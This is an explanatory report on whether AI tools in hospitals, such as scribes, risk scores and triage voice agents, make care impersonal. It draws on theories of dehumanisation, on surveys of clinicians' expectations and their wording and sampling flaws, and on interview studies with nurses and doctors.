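# Clinicians' fears that AI will dehumanise hospital care

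## What clinicians mean when they fear that AI will dehumanise care

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft clinical notes, estimate which patients are likely to get worse, answer patients' phone calls and plan shifts. Many doctors, nurses and hospital leaders expect AI to help their work but also fear that it will dehumanise care. To dehumanise someone is to treat or see them as less than a full person, for example as a diagnosis, a data point or a unit of labour. Much of the worry is about relational care, meaning the listening, explaining, comforting and trust-building that happen between people.

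### AI in an ordinary hospital stay

Suppose a 78-year-old woman being treated for cancer in the United States develops a fever and a cough. She has pneumonia and spends four nights in hospital. The kinds of software in her story are real.

A patient may first encounter AI when she phones the hospital. Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is putting an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line, where nurses assess how urgently callers need help. In a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, and all eight of the institute's locations will now get it, as Hughes reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (2026).

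On the ward, a program called an AI scribe records the doctor taking the patient's history and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to check. The note goes into the electronic health record, the system in which staff read and write patients' notes, orders and results. Epic is the largest American supplier of these systems. By June 2025, 62.6% of hospitals using Epic had adopted AI scribes, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. Epic's customers made up 42.4% of the hospitals in that sample, so the known adopters were a little over a quarter of the sample. A later and much smaller market survey, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, put the share of health systems with AI note-taking at 68%.

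Her record also shows a score for the risk that she will deteriorate. The score comes from decision support, which is software that suggests a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment to a clinician, who decides. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their records systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, and fewer than half used it to recommend treatments. Hospitals that belonged to a larger system were much more likely to have it (86%) than independent ones (37%).

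Hospitals are also adding generative AI, the kind that writes text. In 2024, 31.5% used it inside the record and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Her nurse may well use AI to prepare an explanation of her antibiotics. Twenter (2026), in *Nurses' daily AI use doubles*, reported that 32% of nurses now use AI daily, mainly for patient education, communication and administrative tasks. Explaining things to patients is relational care, so nurses are already using AI for more than paperwork.

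*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, follows a fictional nurse called Susan through a night shift pieced together from real nurses' experiences. An AI scheduling system has given her a shift she asked not to work, and she can find nobody who can override it. While she is with one patient, an alert from a virtual nurse sends her to another who might fall. "Virtual nurse" can mean a remote human on a screen or an AI program that talks to patients. This one is apparently human, though Susan never learns their name or location. She spends much of the night correcting AI summaries and AI-generated orders. An "AI nurse", which is a program, handles discharges from a screen on the wall. It cannot understand an older man's accent, and he throws a shoe at it.

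It is hard to say how many nurses work under a scheduling system like Susan's. Chang and colleagues found that, among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for "scheduling" rose from 51% to 67% in a year, but "scheduling" could just as well refer to patients' appointments as to staff rosters.

### Four fears under one word

Clinicians who say that AI will "dehumanise" care can mean at least four different things.

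Clinicians may fear that staff will come to treat patients as data, for example by looking at the risk score of a woman with pneumonia instead of at her. Schönfelder, Cleland and colleagues (2026), in *The application of artificial intelligence in the context of person-centred care*, see a basic conflict between how AI works and how nurses see patients. AI calculates probabilities from patterns in large datasets, where one data point usually matters little, but the individual patient matters a great deal to a nurse. This contrast seems a bit too simple, because clinical trials also turn people into averages, and few would say that a doctor who prescribes based on a trial has stopped seeing the patient. A lot depends on how the clinician uses the score.

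Or they may mean that the bond between staff and patients will weaken, because a program holds the conversation or because staff give a screen the attention they used to give patients. Schönfelder and colleagues point out that the harm would go beyond comfort. Patients tell more to a nurse they trust, so a nurse who loses that relationship also loses information she needs for good care.

The bond among staff is a separate concern. Susan takes instructions from a colleague she will never meet. A junior doctor who asks a program a question may not ask a senior doctor. Schönfelder and colleagues count relationships within the team as part of person-centred care, partly because nurses who respect one another help each other improve.

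Finally, some clinicians fear that hospitals will manage them like parts of a machine. *Organizational humanization*, a paper on how to define and measure humane workplaces, describes dehumanisation as denying people autonomy, individuality and dignity. A roster that nobody on the ward can change limits staff autonomy fairly directly, whatever its effect on patients.

The same tool can ease one of these fears and worsen another. An AI scribe might let a doctor look at her patient again, but the hospital might use the minutes it saves to add two more appointments to her morning, making her work more like a production line. Evidence that a tool eases one fear therefore doesn't settle the others.

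### Animals and machines

Researchers who study these fears draw on older theory, most of which is not about AI. In *Dehumanization* (2006), the psychologist Nick Haslam asks what people deny when they deny someone's humanity. He separates two sets of traits. The first set, which includes civility, self-control, moral sense and higher reasoning, distinguishes humans from animals. The second, which includes emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of one's own, is central to human nature, whether or not animals share it. When Haslam and his colleagues asked people to rate how far personality traits were unique to humans and how far they were part of human nature, the two sets of ratings were either unrelated or negatively correlated, which suggests that people hold two separate ideas of what is human.

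People can therefore dehumanise others in two ways. One is to deny them reason and civility, which likens them to animals and usually involves disgust or contempt. Haslam's main examples of this form come from ethnic hatred and genocide. The other is to treat people with indifference, as machines or objects that lack warmth, feeling and will. Haslam gives medicine and technology as the typical settings for this second form.

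Nearly all the fear about AI in hospitals is of this machine kind of dehumanisation, for staff as well as patients. It can happen without ill will, as when a doctor likes her patients but spends the round attending to their potassium levels rather than to them as people.

### Six causes, some of them useful

Haque and Waytz (2012), in *Dehumanization in Medicine*, tried to explain why this happens in hospitals, where hardly anyone intends it. For them, dehumanising people means denying them a human mind: the capacity to feel, the capacity to plan and choose, or both. They describe six causes, and they think three of them serve little or no purpose:

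- Deindividuating practices make people anonymous. Doctors disappear into a crowd of white coats, and patients into a crowd of hospital gowns.
- Impaired patient agency comes with being ill. A patient flattened by an infection really can't plan or decide much, and staff may start to see only the inability.
- Dissimilarity is the gap between the sick and the healthy people who treat them. Staff widen it when they call someone "a schizophrenic" rather than a person with schizophrenia.

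The other three come out of the work itself, and Haque and Waytz argue that clinicians need them in small doses:

- Mechanisation means thinking of the body as a system of parts, as when a surgical team refers to a patient by the organ on the table.
- Empathy reduction means turning down one's response to another person's pain. A surgeon who is warm in the clinic has to dampen that warmth in the operating room.
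- Moral disengagement means setting aside one's discomfort at causing harm. A doctor who takes a painful biopsy has to do a little of this to keep a steady hand.

The argument for some emotional distance is that empathy and problem-solving compete for the same limited mental capacity. Haque and Waytz cite a brain-scanning experiment in which doctors who practise acupuncture watched videos of needles going into someone's body. Brain regions linked to empathy for pain responded less in the doctors than in people who weren't doctors, while regions linked to self-control responded more. Distance may also protect clinicians. In another study, health workers who attributed more emotion to a dying patient reported more exhaustion and more disillusionment with their work, especially if they spent a lot of time with patients.

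Haque and Waytz also report evidence on the other side. When researchers randomly gave some radiologists a photograph of the patient's face along with the scan, those radiologists wrote longer reports and made more accurate diagnoses. Radiologists work far from the bedside, and in their case at least, the distance seems to have been doing harm. Neither this result nor the one about exhaustion is strong, since Haque and Waytz cite both from conference presentations. They also say that very little research has tested any of their six causes in real clinical settings, so the list is best read as a set of good guesses about where to look.

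Mechanisation and moral disengagement seem to be the causes of dehumanisation most relevant to AI. Haque and Waytz already worried in 2012 that doctors spend their days with images, slides and graphs, which they called "abstract representations of real human suffering", and a risk score is another such representation.

### What humane care consists of

Haslam describes the harm, as do Haque and Waytz. In *The humanization of healthcare* (2009), Todres, Galvin and Holloway instead ask what care must respect for a patient to feel human. They draw on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies first-person experience, to identify eight dimensions, each with an opposite. The examples in the table are shortened from theirs.

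| Humanising | Dehumanising | An example of the dehumanising side |
|---|---|---|
| Insiderness (life as the person feels it) | Objectification | A doctor at a computer breaks bad news by going through the statistics |
| Agency | Passivity | Staff watch a patient with anorexia so closely that she loses her dignity |
| Uniqueness | Homogenisation | A woman fears that staff see "the disease" and not the professional she also is |
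| Togetherness | Isolation | Staff stand at the foot of the bed and avoid eye contact |
| Sense-making | Loss of meaning | A cancer patient cannot get a treatment that people elsewhere in the country receive |
| Personal journey | Loss of personal journey | A brief consultation deals with a case and skips the life before and after it |
| Sense of place | Dislocation | An office-like unit makes residents with Alzheimer's disease more confused |
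| Embodiment | Reductionist body | A clinician disbelieves back pain because the tests show nothing |

Todres and colleagues treat each row as a spectrum, and they accept that care sometimes belongs near the dehumanising end. One intensive-care patient felt fine until she saw from the staff's activity that her condition was critical, and then she was glad for them to think of her in terms of the monitors. Later she needed them to switch back and ask how she felt, and she noticed that they didn't always find this easy.

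*A lifeworld theory-led action research process for humanizing services*, a later paper that builds on the same framework, stresses that the eight dimensions are points of emphasis rather than a checklist. They give interviewers and their subjects good words for what has gone missing, but they can't be added up into a score to compare two wards. They also say little about staff. Haque and Waytz likewise concentrate on patients and leave the dehumanisation of doctors to future research, so the theory covers fears about colleagues and working conditions less fully than fears about patients.

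### An old complaint and a new hope

These writers found hospitals impersonal even without AI. In 2006 Haslam summarised a long list of criticisms of modern medicine, including too little touch and warmth, too much technology and standardisation, and neglect of what the patient feels. One of his sources, on psychiatry, dates from 1973. Haque and Waytz open with a nurse who sits with her back to the patient, typing, and asks him to rate his pain from one to five. Bournemouth University, where Todres and Galvin developed their framework, cites the Francis report on the appalling care at the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust in England, and adds that patients in many ordinary settings feel "not met as human beings". The fair comparison for AI is therefore with hospital care as it was just before the software arrived, which was often rushed and distracted, because almost anything would look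 dehumanising compared with an ideal bedside manner.

That history also encourages the opposite hope, rehumanisation, that AI will take over routine work and restore time and attention for people. In *Artificial Intelligence in Patient-Centered Care*, an interview study built around both possibilities, Horvath and Lorincz (2026) list less administration and clearer explanations of medical language among the ways AI could rehumanise care. Schönfelder and colleagues agree that AI can support relationships if nurses get to spend the freed time on their patients, but say it can undermine those relationships if managers introduce it mainly for efficiency.

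Those who hope AI will make care more humane and those who fear the opposite mostly agree that software will take over routine tasks. They disagree about who will get the time this frees, which the software doesn't determine. Haque and Waytz's work suggests that if close contact with suffering wears clinicians out, removing the paperwork and leaving only the hard conversations could make care more humane for patients but more tiring for staff.

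### Expectations, experiences and measured effects

Arguments about AI and humane care mix three kinds of claim. An expectation is what someone thinks AI will do, such as a nurse's prediction that patients will hate talking to a program she has never used. A reported experience is what someone says has already happened to them or their patients. A measured effect is a difference that researchers have observed, ideally by comparing similar wards or consultations with and without an AI tool.

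Expectations matter because staff who expect the worst may resist a tool or leave, but they are weak evidence about what the tool does. Experiences are better evidence. Wells and Park built Susan's shift out of experiences, so it gives good reason to think that nights like hers happen, but it doesn't show how often.

Measurement is stronger evidence still, provided it measures the right thing. Chang and colleagues found that 82% of the hospitals with predictive AI had checked it for accuracy and 74% for bias, but a model could pass both checks while the staff who use it stop talking to their patients. The Duke pilot reduced calls routed directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, but a count of calls can't show whether the callers felt brushed off or whether the nurses spent the time they gained on sicker patients.

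## How many clinicians share the fear, according to surveys

The share of clinicians who expect AI to damage their contact with patients ranges from about a third to about two-thirds across surveys. Much of this variation comes from how researchers word the question and who chooses to answer it. Nearly all of these surveys measure expectations, and in several, many respondents had hardly used AI at work.

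### Four answers from the same NHS staff

The Health Foundation, a UK charity that studies health care, has surveyed attitudes to health technology every year since 2023. For the charity's *AI in health care* (2024), the polling company Censuswide questioned 1,292 NHS staff and 7,201 members of the public in June and July 2024, nearly all of them online. The public sample matched the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. The staff sample had at least 125 people from each of six occupational groups, but the Foundation doesn't describe it as representative of the NHS workforce.

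In this survey, 65% of staff agreed that AI would make them feel more distant from patients, and 53% of the public agreed that it would make them feel more distant from NHS staff. Elsewhere, 61.8% of the 12,669 patients in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* feared that AI could reduce their interaction with doctors.

Taken alone, the 65% overstates how much staff fear AI. Of the same staff, 76% supported using it in patient care, only 11% thought it would make care worse, and only 27% picked "AI systems can't show real empathy or kindness" as a main disadvantage. These answers are compatible with the 65% because each question measured something different.

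Staff could agree with the statement about distance without weighing distance against anything else, so the 65% includes people with a mild worry as well as people with a serious one.

The 27% comes from a list of ten possible disadvantages, where each option competed with the others. Staff chose this one most often, just ahead of inaccurate decisions (26%), though the figure is well below the 65%. The option also describes the software rather than the staff. A radiographer may be sure that a program can't be kind without expecting it to come between her and her patients, if all it does is read scans.

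The question about quality was about care overall. A doctor might expect AI to distance her from her patients but improve their care by catching more cancers. At least 54% of staff expected more distance but not worse care, a minimum that assumes everyone who expected worse care also expected more distance. Many of them may see distance as a trade-off for something they want. Others may take "quality of care" to mean clinical results and exclude the relationship with patients.

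The Foundation's question about support for AI in patient care described that care as diagnosing illness and recommending treatment, not talking to patients. Since 65% of staff expected more distance and 76% supported AI, at least 41% must have done both. Opposition to AI is therefore much less common than the expectation of distance.

### Why it is easy to agree

Some people tend to agree with almost any statement in a questionnaire, which survey researchers call acquiescence. They may be in a hurry, want to be polite, or have never thought about the matter before reading one side of it. Researchers can check for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement, such as "AI will make me feel closer to patients", or by asking people to choose between the two views. The Foundation published no such check for the distance statement. The share of staff who would have raised distance unprompted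 is probably well below 65%, though nobody can say by how much.

People's tendency to agree with survey statements also inflates positive results. In the same survey, 57% of staff agreed with "I look forward to using AI as part of my job", and 17% disagreed. When the Foundation offered both a positive and a negative claim, opinion looked much more even, with 44% agreeing that AI would mostly improve jobs in health care and 43% that it would mostly threaten jobs and professional status.

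Answers also depend on details that a survey statement may leave out, such as whether staff check the AI's decisions. The Foundation described six uses of AI to members of the public, telling half that staff would check the AI's decisions and the other half that staff were not expected to. For choosing a medicine or treatment, net support (the share who would be happy minus the share who would not) was plus 15 points with the check and minus 40 without it. Even for writing appointment letters, net support was plus 39 with the check and plus 2 without it.

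A single clause about human oversight, meaning that a person checks the AI's output and can overrule it, changed opinion by as much as 55 points. The distance statement had no such clause and named no particular tool. The description of AI that respondents read beforehand mentioned diagnosis, treatment, planning, research and monitoring at home, but not chatbots or note-taking. Nurses who pictured a talking screen on the ward were in effect answering a different question from those who pictured software for reading X-rays. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship*, a review of research, describes a survey of 105 physicians in which most expected AI not to affect the doctor–patient relationship as long as humans kept oversight.

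### More hope for AI, less patience with technology

Censuswide repeated the survey with 2,027 NHS staff between July and October 2025. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care*, published in March 2026, reported that the share of staff who thought AI would improve care had risen from 49% to 57%. The share who thought it would make care worse was about the same, at 10%, and support for AI in patient care had risen from 76% to 80%. Half of the staff agreed that AI is more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness, while 26% disagreed.

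The 2026 publication gives no result for the statement about distance, so the 65% figure comes only from the summer of 2024. The rise in general optimism doesn't show that staff now worry less about distance, since most of them could be both optimistic and worried about it the first time.

The share of staff who said that existing technology, such as electronic patient records, health apps and monitoring devices, makes care worse also rose from 6% to 19% in a year, although 60% still said it makes care better. The Health Foundation points out that it asked about this technology in the present tense (whether it "makes" care better or worse) but about AI in the future tense (whether it "will make" care better or worse).

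Staff can answer the first question more from experience, while the second asks for a forecast. They seem to be losing patience with their current systems while expecting more from future ones. AI may turn out to be better than a slow records system, but staff may also judge it more harshly once it is another program they have to log in to.

### American doctors are almost evenly split

The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, asked a more balanced question in its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* ("augmented intelligence" is the AMA's term for AI). Between 15 January and 2 February 2026, 1,692 physicians rated how AI tools would affect a series of factors, on a scale from "very harmful" to "very helpful" with a neutral midpoint.

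According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*, 38% of the doctors surveyed expected AI to help the patient-physician relationship and 34% expected it to do harm, which leaves about 28% who expected neither. The AMA correctly calls the result net positive, but with about 1,600 respondents, chance alone could produce a four-point lead, so it is safer to say that doctors were evenly split between help and harm.

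Doctors were less optimistic about their relationship with patients, though, than about most other subjects in the survey. On the same scale, 78% expected AI to help with work efficiency and 74% with diagnosis. Only patient privacy had a worse balance of opinion, with 41% expecting harm and 13% expecting help. The AMA therefore names the relationship as one of doctors' two greatest concerns about AI, even though slightly more of them expect AI to improve it than to damage it.

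The AMA asked the same question in 2023 and 2024. The AMA (2025) gives the shares who expected AI to help in those years, but not the shares who expected it to harm. The AMA's *Big majority of doctors see upsides to using health care AI* reports that 39% in 2023 were "concerned" about AI's effect on the doctor-patient relationship. HealthITAnalytics' *AMA Survey Reveals Physicians’ Sentiments on Healthcare AI* describes the same 39% as seeing AI as potentially harmful to that relationship, so the figure seems comparable with the 34% in 2026.

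| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to help the patient-physician relationship | 34% | 44% | 38% |
| Expect AI to harm it | 39% | not published | 34% |
| More excited than concerned about AI overall | 30% | 35% | 37% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| More concerned than excited | 29% | 25% | about 23% |

Doctors are a little more hopeful about AI's effect on the doctor-patient relationship than they were in 2023, when more of them expected harm than help. But the share expecting help fell by six points between 2024 and 2026, while the share reporting any awareness or use of AI in their practice rose from 66% to 81% and general attitudes to AI improved slightly. Changes in method may explain part of the fall, because in 2026 the AMA also counted incomplete questionnaires and had revised some questions. The AMA warns against strict comparison between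 the years.

The fall still casts some doubt on the idea that clinicians will lose the fear as they become familiar with AI. *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a survey combined with interviews, offers some support for that idea, as it found that doctors who used AI more were more enthusiastic and less apprehensive. But enthusiasts are also more likely to use AI in the first place. And a doctor can come to like AI for her paperwork without changing her mind about how it will affect her conversations with patients.

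### Italy, France, Poland and Germany

Torricelli, Torricelli and colleagues (2025), in *Physician perceptions of artificial intelligence in Northern Italy healthcare*, emailed a questionnaire to 362 hospital doctors, of whom 176 replied. About half were radiologists. When asked for the three main negative effects of AI, 60% of those who answered chose a worse doctor-patient relationship, second only to legal consequences (65%).

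Nearly all of these doctors (98%) also expected AI to bring benefits. The question about negative effects was worded as if there would be some, and a doctor with three choices can include a harm she considers slight. The doctors can't have drawn much on experience, since 71% had rarely or never used AI in their clinical work.

Italian surveys also show that fear for the doctor–patient relationship is separate from fear for one's job, and that answers about jobs vary widely too. In the same northern Italian sample, 71% named fewer medical job opportunities among the main consequences they expected from AI. Yet *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, a review of Italian research, describes a 2021 national survey of radiologists in which 88.9% were not afraid of losing their jobs to AI. Their most common worry was losing standing relative to other doctors. In *Medical clinical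 minds meet artificial intelligence*, a more recent national survey, 56.4% of Italian physicians did not see AI as a threat to their professional role.

*Augmenting, Not Replacing* (2025) surveyed 193 Italian clinicians and medical physicists, mostly in specialties that work with medical images. Respondents could tick, as one of the risks, that AI might break the trust between clinician and patient. In a written comment, one feared that an AI interface would depersonalise the relationship until patients saw the doctor as "an electronic engineer". This is the machine form of dehumanisation that Haslam described, but with the doctor as the person seen as a machine. The survey's definition of AI excluded generative AI, so the answers don't cover chatbots or AI scribes.

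*Use, Concerns, and Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Alati, Pigné and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,625 health professionals and students in France, conducted through an online professional network between December 2024 and March 2025. From a list of concerns, 38.6% selected a deterioration of the relationship with patients, fewer than selected biased algorithms (48.3%) or a lack of transparency (41%). The true share may be somewhat higher, because respondents could skip questions and the researchers calculated the percentages from all participants.

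The Polish evidence is much more limited and doesn't provide a percentage for this fear. Kowalewska (2025), in *Physicians and AI in healthcare*, surveyed 86 doctors between August and November 2023 and found that 68% were ready to adopt AI. Her article discusses damage to the patient-physician relationship, but that concern comes from her review of other people's research. She reports that the doctors themselves worried mainly about legal responsibility, ethics and unreliable tools in unusual cases.

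For *Nurses' perceptions, experience and knowledge regarding artificial intelligence*, Sommer, Schmidbauer and Wahl (2024) surveyed 114 nurses in Bavaria, Germany, in June 2023. Fewer than one in five worked in hospitals. Asked whether AI in nursing was more of an opportunity or more of a danger, 65.7% chose opportunity, 13.7% chose danger and 21.6% couldn't judge. The researchers didn't ask about relationships with patients, so the fear of impersonal care appears only in the free-text answers. One nurse wrote that AI "threatens our jobs and makes care even more impersonal", presumably meaning that care was impersonal already.

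Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues (2025), in *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, reviewed 115 surveys of doctors and trainees published from 2018 to 2024. In the 21 that asked about the patient-physician relationship, 53–57% of respondents believed that AI could harm it by reducing face-to-face cues and trust in doctors. That figure may include doctors who think such harm is possible but unlikely.

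The main results look less contradictory beside the questions that produced them:

| Survey | Respondents | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Foundation | 1,292 NHS staff | Agree or disagree that AI will make them feel more distant from patients | 65% agree |
| Torricelli and colleagues | 159 doctors in northern Italy | Name the three main negative effects | 60% name a worse relationship |
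| Hwang and colleagues | Doctors and trainees in 21 surveys | Say whether AI could harm the relationship | 53–57% say it could |
| Alati and colleagues | 1,625 French professionals and students | Tick concerns on a list | 38.6% tick a worse relationship |
| AMA | About 1,600 US doctors | Rate the effect from very harmful to very helpful | 34% harmful, 38% helpful |
| Health Foundation | 1,292 NHS staff | Pick the main disadvantages from ten | 27% pick lack of empathy |

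The highest figures come from questions that mention only harm. Where respondents could also say that AI would help the relationship, about a third expected harm. The surveys also differ in country and date, so wording can't explain all of the variation, but NHS staff gave both the highest and the lowest figure in the table in the same month. The AMA's figure of about a third is probably the best available estimate of how many doctors expect AI to make the relationship worse on balance, at least for the United States.

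### Who bothers to reply

Even a well-worded survey can mislead if its respondents don't represent clinicians as a whole. In a self-selected sample, people choose whether to take part, so those with strong views or a special interest may be over-represented.

An early British survey, now mainly of historical interest, is an extreme example of a low response rate. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Among Healthcare Staff*, Castagno and Khalifa (2020) invited all 7,538 staff of the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust through an e-newsletter, but only 98 (1.3%) replied. The newsletter carried the link just once because the COVID-19 pandemic broke out soon afterwards.

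Castagno and Khalifa give a margin of error of 9.64%, which describes how far a random sample is likely to differ from the whole group by chance. It doesn't account for how their 98 respondents differed from the 7,440 colleagues who didn't take part. The respondents were not a random sample, since they had read a newsletter, noticed a link about AI and found the time to click on it. The researchers suspected that these people were more interested in AI and more positive about it than other staff, but someone alarmed by AI also has a reason to click.

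The survey also included a leading question about how far staff agreed that "AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons", a claim borrowed from Elon Musk. About 39 respondents (40%) agreed, equal to one in every 190 staff at the trust. Seven of 34 doctors (21%) agreed, compared with 13 of 23 "other" staff (56%), but these groups are small. Of all respondents, 79% thought AI could be useful in their own area of work. None of the questions was about relationships with patients.

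Figures like these tend to lose their context when other researchers repeat them. Sommer and colleagues cite the Royal Free survey as showing that 64% of nurses in Britain had had no contact with AI, but the 64% referred to all 98 respondents, only 23 of whom were nurses.

Later surveys are often larger, but self-selection remains a problem. Kowalewska received 86 replies after a newsletter went to all the doctors on Poland's national register and two medical websites posted the link. Alati and colleagues can't calculate a response rate because the network didn't keep a usable record of how many people it invited. Torricelli and colleagues had a much higher response rate, nearly half, but they invited only 362 doctors, and a great many of those who replied were radiologists. According to Hwang and colleagues, all 115 surveys in their review used convenience samples, meaning whoever the researchers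 could easily reach, and in 99 of them the researchers acknowledged that people with unusual views or knowledge might have been more likely to take part.

Nobody knows whether self-selection makes the surveys overstate or understate the fear of dehumanisation. Clinicians who are curious about AI may be more likely to respond, and keener on it than their colleagues, which would make the fear look less common than it is. Clinicians who are angry about a new system on their ward may also be more likely to respond. A large sample doesn't solve the problem, since 1,600 self-selected people can be as unrepresentative as 98.

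### Doctors, nurses and care assistants

In the Health Foundation's 2024 survey, doctors, dentists, scientific staff and allied health professionals, such as physiotherapists and paramedics, were more likely than nurses and midwives to look forward to using AI in their jobs. Health care assistants, support workers and clerical staff were also among the less keen groups.

Nurses, care assistants and clerical staff may have been less keen for different reasons. Nurses and care assistants spend much of their day washing, feeding, reassuring and talking to patients, so they might feel that they have more to lose. Clerical staff do little of that work, so worries about jobs could explain their answers better, and might explain some of the nurses' answers too. The Foundation didn't publish the distance result by profession, so its survey doesn't show whether nurses expect more distance from patients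 than doctors do.

Gender may also explain part of any gap between doctors and nurses, because most nurses are women. In the northern Italian survey, women were more pessimistic about AI than men. Among the British public in 2024, 28% of women thought AI would improve care, compared with 39% of men.

Nurses as a group do not seem hostile to AI either. In the Bavarian survey, those who saw an opportunity outnumbered those who saw a danger by almost five to one. They were less sure that the benefits would reach patients and the staff caring for them. When Sommer and colleagues asked who would gain most from AI, nearly half of the nurses who answered named administrators and managers, about a quarter named nursing and support staff, and 17.9% named patients.

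Care assistants do much of the most intimate work in a hospital, but they barely appear in this research. The Health Foundation includes them in a category called "other clinical services", and the 115 surveys that Hwang and colleagues reviewed were about doctors and trainees. Researchers therefore know least about care assistants' views on dehumanisation.

### From scepticism to fear

A clinician who expects AI to make care more impersonal isn't necessarily afraid of it. Arvai, Katonai and Mesko (2025), in *Health Care Professionals’ Concerns About Medical AI*, arranged negative attitudes into five steps and used them to review 32 studies:

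- Scepticism is mild doubt and a wish for evidence, without much emotion.
- Reluctance adds hesitation and an unwillingness to take part.
- Anxiety is the point where emotion sets in, as people worry about risks and the unknown.
- Resistance is deliberate opposition, often because someone feels that AI threatens their autonomy or their patients' safety.
- Fear is a deep sense of danger that can lead people to avoid AI altogether.

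Arvai and colleagues suggest that one attitude can grow into the next, so that a sceptical doctor who never gets the evidence she asks for may become reluctant and then anxious. This is plausible, but they didn't follow anyone over time to see whether it happens, and they say they didn't set out to create a validated scale. They chose the five words by looking up synonyms and related terms for "fear" and keeping those that appeared most often in relevant research. They then searched for studies with those words in the title or abstract. This search favoured studies that mention negative attitudes, so the review can't show how common those attitudes are. Arvai and colleagues describe health professionals' general attitude to medical AI as positive.

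The five steps are still useful for interpreting the other surveys, because most questionnaires don't distinguish between them. A nurse who agrees that AI will create distance might be on any step, or on none if she expects this but doesn't much mind.

Unusually, Torricelli and colleagues asked doctors directly what AI made them feel about their future careers, and 34% chose optimism, 30% worry, 13% enthusiasm and 9% anxiety. Since 60% of the same group had named a worse relationship with patients as a main negative effect, at least a fifth of these doctors expected that harm without reporting either worry or anxiety. However, the question was only about their own careers, so some who felt fine about those may still have been worried for their patients.

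## What doctors and nurses say in interviews

Interviews show the reasons behind clinicians' fears and the situations in which they arise, but not how common the fears are. A nurse can explain, for example, which patients or tasks she had in mind when she agreed with a survey statement about distance from patients. Most of the clinicians interviewed about AI welcome some uses of it. They fear losing the contact with patients that they see as part of the treatment or as a source of information, and many also hope that AI will give them more time for that contact.

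### How a review pools interviews

A single interview study may cover only a dozen people, so reviewers combine many studies. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Huotari, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) pooled 26 qualitative studies from 11 countries. Qualitative studies analyse what people say or write in their own words.

The reviewers took themes from the original studies, such as "maintaining personal connection", and counted a theme as a finding if a quotation from a participant supported it. They sorted the resulting 185 findings by meaning into 33 categories, then merged these into five synthesised findings. These cover the benefits of AI, its impact on professional roles, its impact on communication, its technical and financial problems, and its ethics and regulation. One study from Egypt supplied no quotations, so the reviewers described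 it separately. Some nurses in that study refused AI completely because they feared losing the human touch.

The review's synthesised finding on communication draws on 26 of its 185 findings, and 15 of those 26 concern contact between patients and professionals. (The text gives 12, but the table lists 15, and only 15 fits the total.) According to most of the 15, AI can help with technical work but can't provide empathy or an emotional bond, so staff must protect these as AI spreads. According to another nine findings, filed under benefits, AI gives staff more time for patients.

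These numbers don't show how many people hold each view, because a study that sorts its interviews into many themes contributes many findings even if it had few participants. Four studies from Bangladesh supply 74 of the 185 findings, including six of the 15 about contact with patients.

The review also leaves out doctors. Huotari and colleagues had planned to include them, but dropped 77 studies after deciding that including doctors would make the number of studies unmanageable and overshadow other professions. Their results describe nurses, midwives, radiographers, pharmacists and other professionals.

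### Presence and touch as treatment

Karnehed, Larsson and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating artificial intelligence in home healthcare*, interviewed 14 nurses in Sweden who treat slow-healing wounds in patients' homes. The treatment can be painful, and the nurses said patients need to trust them to go along with it. If the same nurse comes each time, the patient doesn't have to explain again that she showers first, takes a painkiller and waits for the anaesthetic to work, and the two have a moment to chat. The nurses said that without that relationship, patients often became uncomfortable and mistrustful.

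The nurses also use their hands and noses to assess wounds. One described pressing on skin that looked fine and feeling it sink, a sign of damage underneath. Another could sometimes recognise a bacterial infection by its smell and pointed out that a photograph can make the coating on a wound look yellow when it is really grey-green. The nurses worried that AI would reduce patients to medical objects or data points.

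Touch gives the nurse information and gives the patient company and reassurance. Technology may eventually provide the information as well as touch does. Karnehed and colleagues mention dressings with sensors that detect changes in temperature and chemistry. But a better sensor wouldn't replace the company, and it might give a manager a reason to send the nurse less often.

Amann, Vayena and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 stroke survivors, six relatives and 14 professionals, half of them doctors, in Germany and Switzerland for *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*. Survivors and clinicians feared that AI would slowly dehumanise care. One professional thought that colleagues might fixate on the AI and pay less attention to patients and their wishes. A stroke can damage speech, so talking can be part of the treatment. One survivor said that talking to someone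 in depth had helped with both low mood and language.

A British midwife quoted in Huotari and colleagues' review said that women do better when they know their midwife, though nobody really knows why, and that technology can't make a woman feel connected to someone. If she is right that nobody knows why, a hospital that used software to replace some meetings with midwives couldn't be sure what it was removing.

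### What clinicians learn from faces and small talk

Clinicians also value contact with patients because they learn from it. For *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, Rainey, McFadden and Gill (2026) interviewed six clinicians and seven members of the public in Northern Ireland. A retired nurse recalled seeing from patients' faces and body language on ward rounds that they were unsure about something, and going back afterwards to talk to them. An oncologist said that a few seconds with a patient can reveal a lot.

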